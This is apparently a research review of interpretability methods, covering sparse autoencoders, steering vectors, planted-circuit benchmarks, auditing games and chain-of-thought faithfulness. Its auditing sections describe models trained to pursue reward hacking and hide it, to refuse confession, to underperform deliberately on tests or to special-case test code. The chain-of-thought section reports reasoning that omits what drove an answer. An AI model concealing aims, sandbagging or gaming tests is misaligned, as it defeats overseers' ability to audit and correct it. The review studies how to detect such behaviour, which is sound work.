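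In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million tokens for the same number of steps. With 25 or 50 million tokens, the SAEs' reconstructions preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did. On a test that recovers a concept from a single feature, results were broadly similar for every amount of data. SAEs trained on less data sometimes did better on other tests, such as how well a language model could describe their features.

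The features themselves were much less similar. Ghosh and colleagues used Paulo and Belrose's rule, and also counted features for which the encoder and decoder merely agreed on a partner, however weak the resemblance. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE type | Training tokens | Agreed on a partner | Shared feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| Standard (ReLU) | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
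| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

Agreeing on a partner is a weak criterion for matching features. In one pair that met it, the feature from the smaller SAE responded to cancer and other medical topics, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

These figures don't show how much of the mismatch comes from having less data. Measuring that would require comparing two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens each, with different seeds. Paulo and Belrose found overlaps of 30% and 42% on other models with identical data, so 29% may not be far below the highest overlap one could expect. The comparison may also make the smaller SAEs look better than they are. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matching features have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had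 started from the same random weights.

### Steering vectors that work on only some prompts

A steering vector can also have very different effects on different prompts. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions on the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. To get a steering vector for each dataset, they averaged the difference between the activations for the answer that shows a trait, such as sycophancy, and those for the answer that doesn't. They then added the vector to the activations at seven strengths, some negative. They measured success by the slope of a line relating steering strength to the model's preference for the answer with the trait.

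A positive average slope can hide failures. If the slope is 2 on 60% of prompts and −1 on the other 40%, the average is 0.8 and the vector appears to work. Tan and colleagues found that on several datasets, steering pushed the model the wrong way on almost half of the inputs. Some of the variation depended on whether the intended answer was labelled A or B, or was "yes" or "no". Balancing these labels in the data used to make the vectors did not remove the bias.

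They also added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually still worked, though less well on average, especially for Qwen. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with both kinds of prompt. This is a problem for steering a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

Researchers may be able to predict which steering vectors will be unreliable. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering works better when the activation differences from individual examples point in a similar direction to their average, and when the activations for the two behaviours form clearly separate clusters. Researchers can measure both properties before steering the model. If half the differences point one way and half point another, the average vector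 may represent neither group well.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that looked alike but had different effects. Both were active on green-related text, and both directly promoted words for green. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the second did nothing. The second feature fed into later features for numerical colour codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue. Someone who had tested it only on the question about grass would have concluded that it had no effect.

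To test whether such connections help in general, the researchers assembled ten groups of three to five similar features, in which only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to have that effect. A score of 0 meant always ranking the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that most activated each feature, and 0.381 when it also saw the later features each one connects to. Anthropic calls the results preliminary, and ten groups is a small sample. Still, 0.457 is hardly better than guessing, which suggests that the usual method of describing a feature by the texts that most activate it is a poor guide to when the feature will affect the model's output.

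### Several valid descriptions or error

Two analyses that disagree may both be right. The best support for this view comes from a 2026 paper by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* estimated how likely each SAE feature was to reappear when training was repeated with a new seed. Stable features carried most of the information that mattered for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. But the paper also found that the unstable features reflected low-dimensional structure that recurred across seeds, although SAEs divided it up differently each time.

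Suppose, for example, that a model represents numbers around a circle, as Goodfire claims for Llama. One SAE might cover the plane of the circle with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each direction in one SAE is at least 60 degrees from every direction in the other, so their cosine similarity is never above 0.5. By Paulo and Belrose's rule, the SAEs share no features, even though both describe the same plane. Researchers could reasonably claim that the model uses the plane, but not that any of the six directions has a special meaning.

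This defence doesn't account for every unstable result. "Questions about songs" is a fair summary of the Quora sentences that activate neuron 221, but it is false as a general account of the neuron. Some of the variation between circuits is also estimation error, since *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports a new version of EAP that reduces the variation from resampling. The circuits that Makou and colleagues compared seem to be versions of one mechanism with a few interchangeable connections, so they differ much less than two rival algorithms would.

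Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that instability alone can't distinguish several valid circuits from noise. More data could help. Researchers could repeat a search with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 prompts, using exact effects where feasible. If the overlap between the circuits kept rising towards 1, that would suggest sampling error. If it levelled off and the circuits fell into a few groups that each matched the model closely, several circuits would be equally good by that test. Some results for GPT-2 Small already suggest separate groups, though a few borderline connections could produce the same pattern.

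Researchers can also test each circuit on the prompts that produced the others, as Makou and colleagues did. A finding of no difference means little unless the test can detect a real one, so they trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue, the model had to either copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. They then ran their usual search and tests on these six models and found differences in both the circuits and what the circuits did.

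For SAEs, the missing experiment would vary the seed and the data separately, and include several SAEs trained on the full amount of data. It should compare small groups of related features rather than whole SAEs. Sixteen thousand directions will normally span all 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations whatever they represent, so two whole SAEs would appear to match even if they had learned nothing. If small groups matched across seeds much better than random groups of the same size, that would suggest the SAEs had found the same structure.

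Researchers could check steering in a similar way by making two vectors from separate halves of the training examples and applying both to the same new prompts. If both vectors shifted the model's behavior in the wrong direction on the same prompts, the model would be responding to those prompts in a consistently different way, which a better explanation should account for. If the vectors failed on different prompts, noise in the vectors would be the more likely cause.

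## Whether tests with planted answers carry over to real models

Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two different rules, which let them check that their search detects two mechanisms. Many researchers test their methods on such planted answers, which are mechanisms or habits that someone has built or trained into a model. Planted answers provide the ground truth that ordinary models lack, but a method that finds them may not find what a model learned by itself.

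The most artificial tests with planted answers use no language model. For example, Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 known features. Other tests, from most to least artificial, use transformers whose weights researchers generate with a program, small models trained to contain a chosen circuit, and full-sized language models with a hidden behavior.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

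*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what a transformer can do. One type of operation changes the value at each token separately, as an MLP does. Another selects some tokens for each position and averages a value over them, as attention does.

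Their main example computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". It first sets a variable, is_x, to 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere, and then averages is_x over all tokens up to the current one. For the text "xacx", it gives:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiled model has two layers and a residual stream with 14 entries. Twelve entries hold the input, one holds is_x, and one holds the fraction. The MLP in the first layer computes is_x, and the attention step in the second layer averages it to get the fraction. The first layer's attention step and the second layer's MLP do nothing. A researcher's claim that a certain entry stands for "this token is an x" can therefore be checked against the known answer.

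To score a method that searches for circuits, researchers can list every connection that might carry information. With the input, the four steps and the output, this model has 15. The program needs only four of them:

- from the input to the first MLP, which reads the token;
- from the first MLP to the second attention step, which reads is_x;
- from the input to the second attention step, which reads the positions;
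- from the second attention step to the output.

The method gives each connection a score. Researchers then grade the ranking by AUROC, which they also use for detection and fuzzing tests. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true connection scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, counting a tie as half.

Suppose a method patches each connection with its activation from another prompt of the same length. Three of the true connections will affect the output. The one that carries positions won't, because the positions are the same in both prompts, so it ties at zero with all 11 false connections. Of the 44 pairs of a true and a false connection, the method ranks 33 correctly and ties on 11, and its AUROC is

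$$\frac{33 + \tfrac12\cdot 11}{44} = 0.875 .$$

It measured every effect accurately but still loses points because of the ambiguity about positions that Miller and colleagues found in a compiled model.

Compiled models are also very unlike trained ones. Each variable has its own part of the residual stream, most weights are zero, and there is no superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to reduce the difference by training a projection that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed models dropped unnecessary features and put less important ones in superposition. But components that did nothing before compression still do nothing afterwards.

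### Training a model to contain a chosen circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train an ordinary transformer to implement a known circuit. They assign each part of the circuit to a component of the transformer, then swap activations between inputs during training. If swapping a value in the circuit would change the answer from 3 to 5, swapping the assigned component's activation must also change the transformer's answer from 3 to 5.

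A network can meet this requirement and still do computation outside the circuit. Suppose the program is $3x+2$ and the network has three units. The assigned unit could compute the whole answer while the second adds $x$ and the third subtracts it. The output would be correct, and swapping the assigned unit would have the right effect. Gupta and colleagues therefore also penalise the network whenever swapping an unassigned component changes its output.

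Gupta and colleagues made 86 models in this way. One contains a simplified version of the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to choose names, and the rest contain circuits from compiled programs. The 16 main models met both requirements perfectly on held-out inputs. For one program, they found that the model's weights were much closer to those of an ordinarily trained model than to those of a compiled one.

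However, the planted circuit is correct only for some interventions. When the researchers replaced activations with their averages, only the components assigned to the circuit affected the output, but when they set activations to zero (zero ablation), some other components did too. Gupta and colleagues accept that the planted circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, though they add that many researchers already consider zero ablation unreliable.

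Tests on the models showed differences between methods that earlier tests had not. ACDC, the search that removes connections one at a time, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep. The two had seemed about equally good on circuits that people had found by hand. Edge attribution patching (EAP) did badly, but a version that measures the gradient at several points instead of one (EAP-IG) was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

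Some of this ranking may come from how the models were made. Their gradients were very small, possibly because Gupta and colleagues trained them until they met both requirements perfectly. Small gradients would handicap EAP and subnetwork probing, which both rely on gradients, and ordinary models may not have gradients this small.

Gupta and colleagues defend their benchmark as a worst-case analysis, arguing that a method that can't find the circuit in a tiny model with a single task will not give faithful results in a state-of-the-art one. This is the main defence of such benchmarks, but it works only if the method fails because the problem is too hard for it, not because of an oddity in how the tiny model was trained. Success is also only weak evidence that a method will work on a real language model, which does a great many tasks with the same components. Gupta and colleagues did not evaluate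 SAEs, because their models have too few features for a meaningful test.

### Benchmarks on models without an answer key

*MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing methods on real models, including GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks are choosing names, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Researchers can develop their methods on public data, but the leaderboard uses private test data, which for the names task includes names that appear nowhere in the public data.

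One track tests methods that look for circuits. Nobody knows the true circuit for these tasks, so the benchmark uses faithfulness instead, with activations from a matched prompt as the ablation. Researchers measure it at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the connections, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(k)|\,dk .$$

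A high CPR means that the method found components that help with the task, and a low CMD means that its circuits behave like the full model. A method whose circuits have a faithfulness of 1.5 at nearly every size gets a CPR of about 1.5 and a CMD of about 0.5. A method with a faithfulness of 0.9 gets about 0.9 and 0.1, which is worse on CPR but better on CMD.

EAP-IG did best on average. Mueller and colleagues also trained one model to contain a known circuit for the names task, following Gupta and colleagues' approach. This makes it possible to compare how methods rank with an answer key and without one:

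| Method | Known circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small: CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP with average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP with activations from a matched prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, using activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Exact patching had the best score on GPT-2 Small but did worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few prompts, because exact patching is slow, and that testing connections one at a time can miss their joint effects. The ranking of the two versions of EAP also reverses. The version that uses matched prompts has a large advantage on GPT-2 Small, where the final test uses the same kind of replacement, but not when the test is whether it found the right connections.

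These reversals come from only one planted model, so they could reflect a peculiarity of that model. If they held up across many such models, a good CMD would be poor evidence that a method had found the connections a model uses.

The other track tests methods that look for a particular variable in the activations. It uses a hypothesis about the model's algorithm in place of ground truth. For addition, the hypothesis is that the model carries the one. Adding 17 + 25 requires a carry, while 30 + 47 doesn't. If researchers take the supposed carry from the second sum and insert it into the first, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. A method's score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is how often the model gives the predicted answer over many such swaps.

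Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a linear map from examples of the hypothesised variable, did best overall. Public sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than the model's raw dimensions. For example, on the easier science questions, SAE features for the position of the correct answer in Llama averaged 55% across layers, compared with 69% for raw dimensions.

The carry was harder to find. In Llama, DAS averaged 54% and reached 65% in its best layer. DAS may not be good enough to find the carry, or Llama may not use one. In Goodfire's account, the same model represents numbers on circles and adds them without a carry. If that is right, even a perfect method should fail to find one. The multiple-choice hypothesis fits Llama much better, since swaps of the answer itself succeeded 94% of the time. The benchmark can rank methods when its hypothesis is right, but a low score doesn't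 show whether the method or the hypothesis is at fault.

Both problems recur in later results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. No method won on both scores. The method with the highest CPR combined several existing methods and reached 2.43 on the names task in GPT-2 Small. Averaged over circuit sizes, its circuits favored the right name more than twice as strongly as the full model did. These circuits may help researchers find components that support the task, but they poorly describe how strongly the full model favors the right name.

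In the other track, one team improved on DAS with maps that were non-linear during training. The average score for finding a city's country in Llama rose from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues ask for more controls, because Sutter and colleagues had shown that such flexible maps may find variables that the model doesn't contain.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method meant to cope with the hydra effect. It patches sets of attention heads while holding some later components at their normal values, so that these can't compensate. In GPT-2 Small, ordinary patching gives the backup heads for names a larger effect (0.74) than the main heads they back up (0.14). The newer method gives the main heads the larger effect (1.16, against 0.60 for the backup heads).

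On the benchmark's public test data, their method had a better CMD than the published circuits of a recent rival, Matryoshka Attribution, and also did better on two measures that Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose. The first is how much removing a circuit harms the task. The second subtracts the average harm to other tasks, so a circuit would score 60% if removing it lowered performance by 90% on names and 30% elsewhere. Which method leads still depends on which measure researchers choose. They also show two rankings of components where one is better by both CPR and CMD, while the other is better by a new measure that gives more weight to small circuits.

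### Hiding a habit in a full-sized model

Researchers can also train an ordinary language model to have a secret habit, then ask people who don't know the habit to find it. The model is as large and complicated as a real one, but the answer key is less detailed, because the researchers know what they trained the model to do but not how it does it.

Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to aim for reward hacking, which means getting high ratings by exploiting flaws in the rating system, and then trained it to conceal that aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the aim. The investigators could search some of the training documents, which DeepMind's team objected to. In another game that *AuditBench* cites, investigators who could only prompt the models failed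 to identify the models that deliberately did badly on tests.

One game gives only a few results, and the same people can't play again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B and replaced the human teams with an AI agent. Each model has one of 14 habits, such as deferring to users who are wrong, or giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. The researchers planted each habit in some models with conversations that show it, and in others with 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which makes four models per habit.

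The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the model. In most runs it also gets one extra tool. At the end it makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if another language model judges that any of them describes the habit. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools:

| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
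| Choosing how the model's answer begins, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |

The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts and collects the results. Without it, the agent did no better with the last three tools than with chat alone.

Tools that examine activations helped on only some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that learned the habit from documents and were given the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. On models that learned the habit from conversations and were given the stronger training, no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 points.

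A tool can provide good evidence without making the agent more successful, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One of their models cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the tests. An SAE found features for the format of programming-contest problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. In other cases the agent ignored the tool. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent could have the model continue plain text without a helper, it never did. Tools can also mislead. Steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they didn't have.

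SAEs helped in some cases. One set of models was sceptical of laws regulating AI. On the version that was trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the agent found this habit in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The features pointed it towards regulation, and it confirmed the habit by asking questions. This is good evidence that the SAE gave a useful hint, but not that the features accurately describe how the model produces its scepticism, because the answer key covers only the habit.

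The success rates are also a poor measure of false alarms, because every model has a planted habit and an agent succeeds if one of its ten guesses is right. Someone who audits a real model needs to know which guesses to believe and whether there is anything to find. Researchers could test for false alarms by adding models with no planted habit and penalizing wrong guesses. They could also have an agent make ten guesses without examining the model, to measure how often guessing alone succeeds, since some habits, such as flattery, are easy to guess.

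### Traces that make planted habits easy to find

Planting a habit may itself leave signs that a naturally acquired habit would not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that had received extra training (fine-tuning) on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts from the web and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

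$$\bar\delta_j = \text{average of}\ \left(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_j^{\text{original}}\right).$$

These differences revealed a great deal about the subject of the extra training, which suggests that the training also affected text on other subjects. When the researchers translated the differences into the words they most resembled, between 20% and 80% of the top words were relevant to the training subject, depending on the model. When they steered the baking model with one of the differences and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began to write a baking manual.

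The researchers then gave these results to an AI agent and asked it what each model's extra training had been about. With five questions to each model, the agent identified the general subject for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models, without seeing the activation differences, did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The agent with the activation differences reached 82% without asking any questions.

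Minder and colleagues think the models overfitted. When a model's training documents are all about cakes, it can predict all of them better by always making cake-related words more likely. When they replaced the part of the activations along this direction with values from the original model, predictions on the training documents got worse, but predictions on unrelated text improved for two of the three models they tested.

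When Minder and colleagues applied the same method to ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, they found almost no readable traces. A method that relies on these traces could therefore do very well on planted habits but fail on habits that a model picks up in ordinary training.

The *AuditBench* results only partly fit this objection. As it predicts, models trained on documents were easier to audit, and activation tools helped most on the easiest group. But those tools still did worse than prompting with a helper. One reason may be that none of them compared the model with its original version, the comparison that makes the traces visible. The objection is a reason to distrust a tool's success on planted models, but not to discount its failures on them, unless the planting itself put the tool at a disadvantage.

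### Concepts without an exact definition

A more basic objection would apply even if planting left no traces. Researchers can check an explanation of a toy problem because they already have exact definitions of everything in it. In the compiled program, is_x is 1 when the token is "x" and 0 otherwise. If a method finds a direction that is active on both "x" and "X", everyone can agree that it found something other than is_x.

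People have no such definition of deception or of a goal. Suppose a method reports that a direction in a chat model stands for deception, and the direction is active when the model lies, bluffs in a game and writes dialogue for a villain. Researchers would have to decide which of these count as deception before they could judge the method, and the model might not group them the same way. A method's success in finding is_x doesn't show that it can identify deception, because the compiler had already fixed what counts as is_x before the test began.

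Trained-in habits are an intermediate case. A description such as "defers to users even when they are wrong" is clear enough that a judge can usually tell whether a guess matches it. That may be all the definition researchers need if they only want to find such habits. Explaining the full mechanism requires much more, because a description of the habit doesn't specify which intermediate quantities the model computes.

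### Making planted answers more realistic

Several designs address the problem of traces. Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into the training documents. Adding one ordinary text for every ten documents made the traces much weaker, and with equal numbers the agent no longer identified the general subject on average. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Researchers who use this remedy have to check that the model still has the habit, since missing a habit that the model hardly learned isn't evidence that a tool is bad. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much ordinary text as possible without losing the habit, but say they can't be sure that no other artefacts remain.

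*AuditBench* uses variety for a similar purpose. Nobody knows which way of planting a habit best resembles how a future model might acquire one, so Sheshadri and colleagues advise testing tools against habits planted in many ways. They also refined their tools on only 12 of the 56 models. They still consider the planted habits easier to find than habits that emerge more diffusely in training.

Gupta and colleagues suggest planting several circuits in one model and spreading each variable over part of a component's activations. This would make the model more like a real one, in which many tasks share the same parts. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers avoid planting, but nobody knows their circuits in advance.

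Researchers could first test whether success transfers by making the planted models gradually more realistic and measuring each tool's advantage over chat alone. If the advantage stayed at 20 points as they mixed in more ordinary text and strengthened the training against confession, it would be reasonable to expect some of it to remain on a real model. For tools that examine activations, the results so far suggest that the advantage does not last. The advantage of activation differences disappeared when ordinary text was mixed in equally, and the gain in *AuditBench* became a loss on models that resisted confession better.

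A stronger test would use habits that nobody planted. Researchers would first rank several tools on models with planted habits and publish the ranking. They would then give the tools to investigators of real models that had behaved badly for unknown reasons. Each investigator would name the training data they suspected, and the developer would retrain the model without those data to see whether the behaviour stopped. If five tools ranked in the same order both times, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because five tools can be ordered in 120 ways.

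Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers would probably have to start with small ones. The test would also confirm only which data caused the behaviour. To find out whether success at recovering circuits transfers, researchers would need to check whether the methods that best recover planted circuits also best predict the effects of new interventions on ordinary models. The reversal between exact patching's two scores is a reason to run that comparison on many planted models before relying on either score.

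## Whether explanations in words can be checked

Researchers can compare a planted circuit with the one a method finds, connection by connection. They can't do that with an explanation in ordinary sentences, which is easier to read but has no agreed form. Such explanations come from two sources. One is the chain of thought that a reasoning model writes before it answers. People often read it as the model's own account of how it reached the answer, but it may leave out factors that affected the answer. The other is a verbaliser, a language model that researchers train to describe another model's activations in words. It has access to those activations, but its description may be a guess.

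### Adding a cue to the question

The best-known test of written reasoning uses multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model answers B. Researchers ask again with a cue added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C, and the model switches to C. Only the cue changed, so it presumably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the reasoning mentions the professor. Chen, Benton and colleagues used this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) and found that the reasoning may not reveal the information a model relies on.

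In this test, researchers know one thing that influenced the answer, so they can check the explanation against it. The usual measure is the share of switched answers whose reasoning discloses the cue. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that this share was 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. They also found some evidence that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, make disclosure less common. This may be because a tidy argument for C scores better than an admission that the professor's opinion decided the answer.

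How often a model acknowledges the hints it is given can depend on the type of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Someone could therefore make the model look faithful or unfaithful by choosing which type of hint to test.

Chance also affects the rate. Suppose a model first gives an answer other than C to each of 1,000 questions. When researchers ask again without the cue, it switches to C on 50 of them, and when they add the cue, it switches on 200. About 50 of those 200 switches would probably have happened anyway, and in those cases the model had no influence to disclose. A model that disclosed every real influence would therefore do so on about 150 of the 200 switches, for a score of about 75%.

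If the cue did cause the switch to C, reasoning that omits the cue is good evidence of unfaithfulness. Mentioning the cue is much weaker evidence of faithfulness. A model that comments on anything unusual in a prompt would mention even cues that had no effect. Another model might write that it will ignore the professor and then choose C anyway. Researchers could detect the habit of mentioning every cue by measuring how often the model credits the cue when its answer didn't change. Even then, they would have tested only the influence they planted, and the rest of the reasoning could still be wrong.

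### Contradictions, cuts and missing text

Researchers can also look for unfaithful reasoning without adding a cue, by checking whether a model contradicts itself on ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer yes to both "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?", giving a different argument each time. If it does this consistently, something other than those arguments is probably producing the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used this method and found that reasoning models did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

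Another approach is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* describes earlier work on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after they remove the second half, it apparently didn't depend on that half, although the model may have compensated for the loss, as networks do after an ablation. If the answer changes, the text does influence the model, but it may not be a complete account of what the model computed. The tests need checking too, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes a framework for examining how reliable they are.

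The 59% rate is from January 2025, and findings by OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra and by Anthropic on Claude Mythos 5.2 suggest that newer models are harder to monitor by reading what they write. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning could produce two short lines that are true but almost useless. *Lie to Me* describes research that separates faithfulness from monitorability because a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it omits key factors. High disclosure rates on older models therefore give little assurance to someone who has to supervise a newer one.

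### When one model's reasoning leads others to the same answer

A good explanation should lead its reader to the intended conclusion. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) tested this with models as the readers. They took one model's written reasoning, used another model to remove any explicit statement of the answer, and inserted the rest where a third model would normally write its own reasoning. They did this with five open models on 100 medical calculations and 100 problems that required inferring an instruction from sample inputs and outputs.

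Shared reasoning raised agreement between the models from a baseline of 25% to 66% on the medical calculations, and from 54% to 62% on the other task. Some of this agreement was on the same wrong answer. GPT-OSS-20B got 45% of the medical calculations right with no reasoning, but 26% when given reasoning from the weaker OpenThinker-7B. In a study with 15 participants, people also tended to prefer the reasoning that produced more agreement.

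These results show that the text can guide a reader, but they don't show that it describes what the model computed. Pal and colleagues treat these as separate questions. For example, Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 would lead almost any reader to 95, although it didn't match what the tracing tools found. Conversely, a model might write down exactly what it did in a form that no other model could follow.

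Training can also increase agreement without improving accuracy. After Pal and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek model on the medical calculations, its reasoning made other models agree 39% of the time, up from 11%, but their accuracy stayed at about 30%.

### Training a model to describe activations

A verbaliser starts from the activations instead of from what the model wrote. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to answer questions about the activations of the model they were copied from. An activation oracle's prompt contains a layer number, some placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether the text is positive. After the second layer, the researchers add one of the activations to the oracle's own activation at each placeholder. If $h$ is the oracle's activation and $v$ is the one to explain, the result is

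$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The scaling makes the added vector as long as the existing one, so activations from different layers arrive at a similar strength.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle answers questions about hidden instructions, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text's sentiment, language or truth. In the rest, it receives 1 to 20 activations and predicts the words that came just before or after them. The right answers come from the text or its labels, so the researchers could train the oracles without knowing what the model was "thinking".

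The researchers then tested the oracles on secrets planted in a model. In one test, 20 versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B hinted at a secret word but never stated it. An oracle trained only on the original Gemma named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The researchers had mixed 90% ordinary chat into the training data used to plant the secret, to reduce the easily readable traces that narrow training leaves.

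Anthropic's natural language autoencoders need no questions or labels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of the target model together. The verbaliser turns an activation $h$ into a description $z$, and the reconstructor $R$ turns the description back into an activation. Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2 .$$

The score is explained variance, a measure also used for SAEs. Before the main training, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a text, and fine-tuned both copies on its summaries. This brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and the main training raised it to 0.6–0.8.

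A description can score highly because the reconstructor can use it, even if it is false or a person can't understand it. In early experiments without the summaries, some verbalisers produced increasingly garbled text as their scores rose. To check the final versions for a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. The summaries may still have influenced what the verbaliser describes, and the researchers acknowledge that using them introduced unknown biases.

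They also tested the descriptions on facts they expected the activations to contain, such as a user's occupation. Performance improved during training, sometimes by very little. On one classification test, the score of the verbaliser for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. But they note that a language model would probably do well on all these tests if it just read the original text.

### Guessing from the input or from memory

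If an activation contains enough information to work out the original text, a verbaliser can reconstruct the text and answer questions about it as any reader would. It can also draw on what it learned in its own training. This undermines many tests of verbalisers. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether verbalisers provide anything more. They call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal state but not by prompting the model.

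Researchers first gave a language model the input text and the question, without any activations. The questions came from earlier evaluations of verbalisers and covered facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. With Llama 3.1 8B, the text-only model averaged 64%, the same as a trained verbaliser. With Ministral 8B, it averaged 68%, compared with 61% for the verbaliser. These questions therefore can't show that a verbaliser has read anything from the activations that a model couldn't get from the input text.

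Li and colleagues then checked whether the activations contained enough of the text for this kind of guessing. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from Llama's activations, and had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the reconstruction alone. The ordinary Llama got 82% of the currencies right, compared with 79% for the verbaliser, and did about as well or better on most of the other subjects.

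To find out whose knowledge a verbaliser uses, they taught the target model facts about invented people and did not teach them to the verbaliser. In one version of these facts, a person's name was a clue to their country or tastes. In another, the researchers shuffled the facts so that names were no longer a clue, and in the last they made up the countries and foods as well. These are the results for country of origin with Llama:

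| Facts taught to the target model | Text only | Trained verbaliser |
|---|---|---|
| Names give a clue | 36% | 72% |
| Facts shuffled | 2% | 3% |
| Countries also invented | 0% | 0% |

Verbalisers did well only when they could guess the answer from the name. They gave the stereotypical answer more often than the learned one when reading activations from the model that had learned the shuffled facts.

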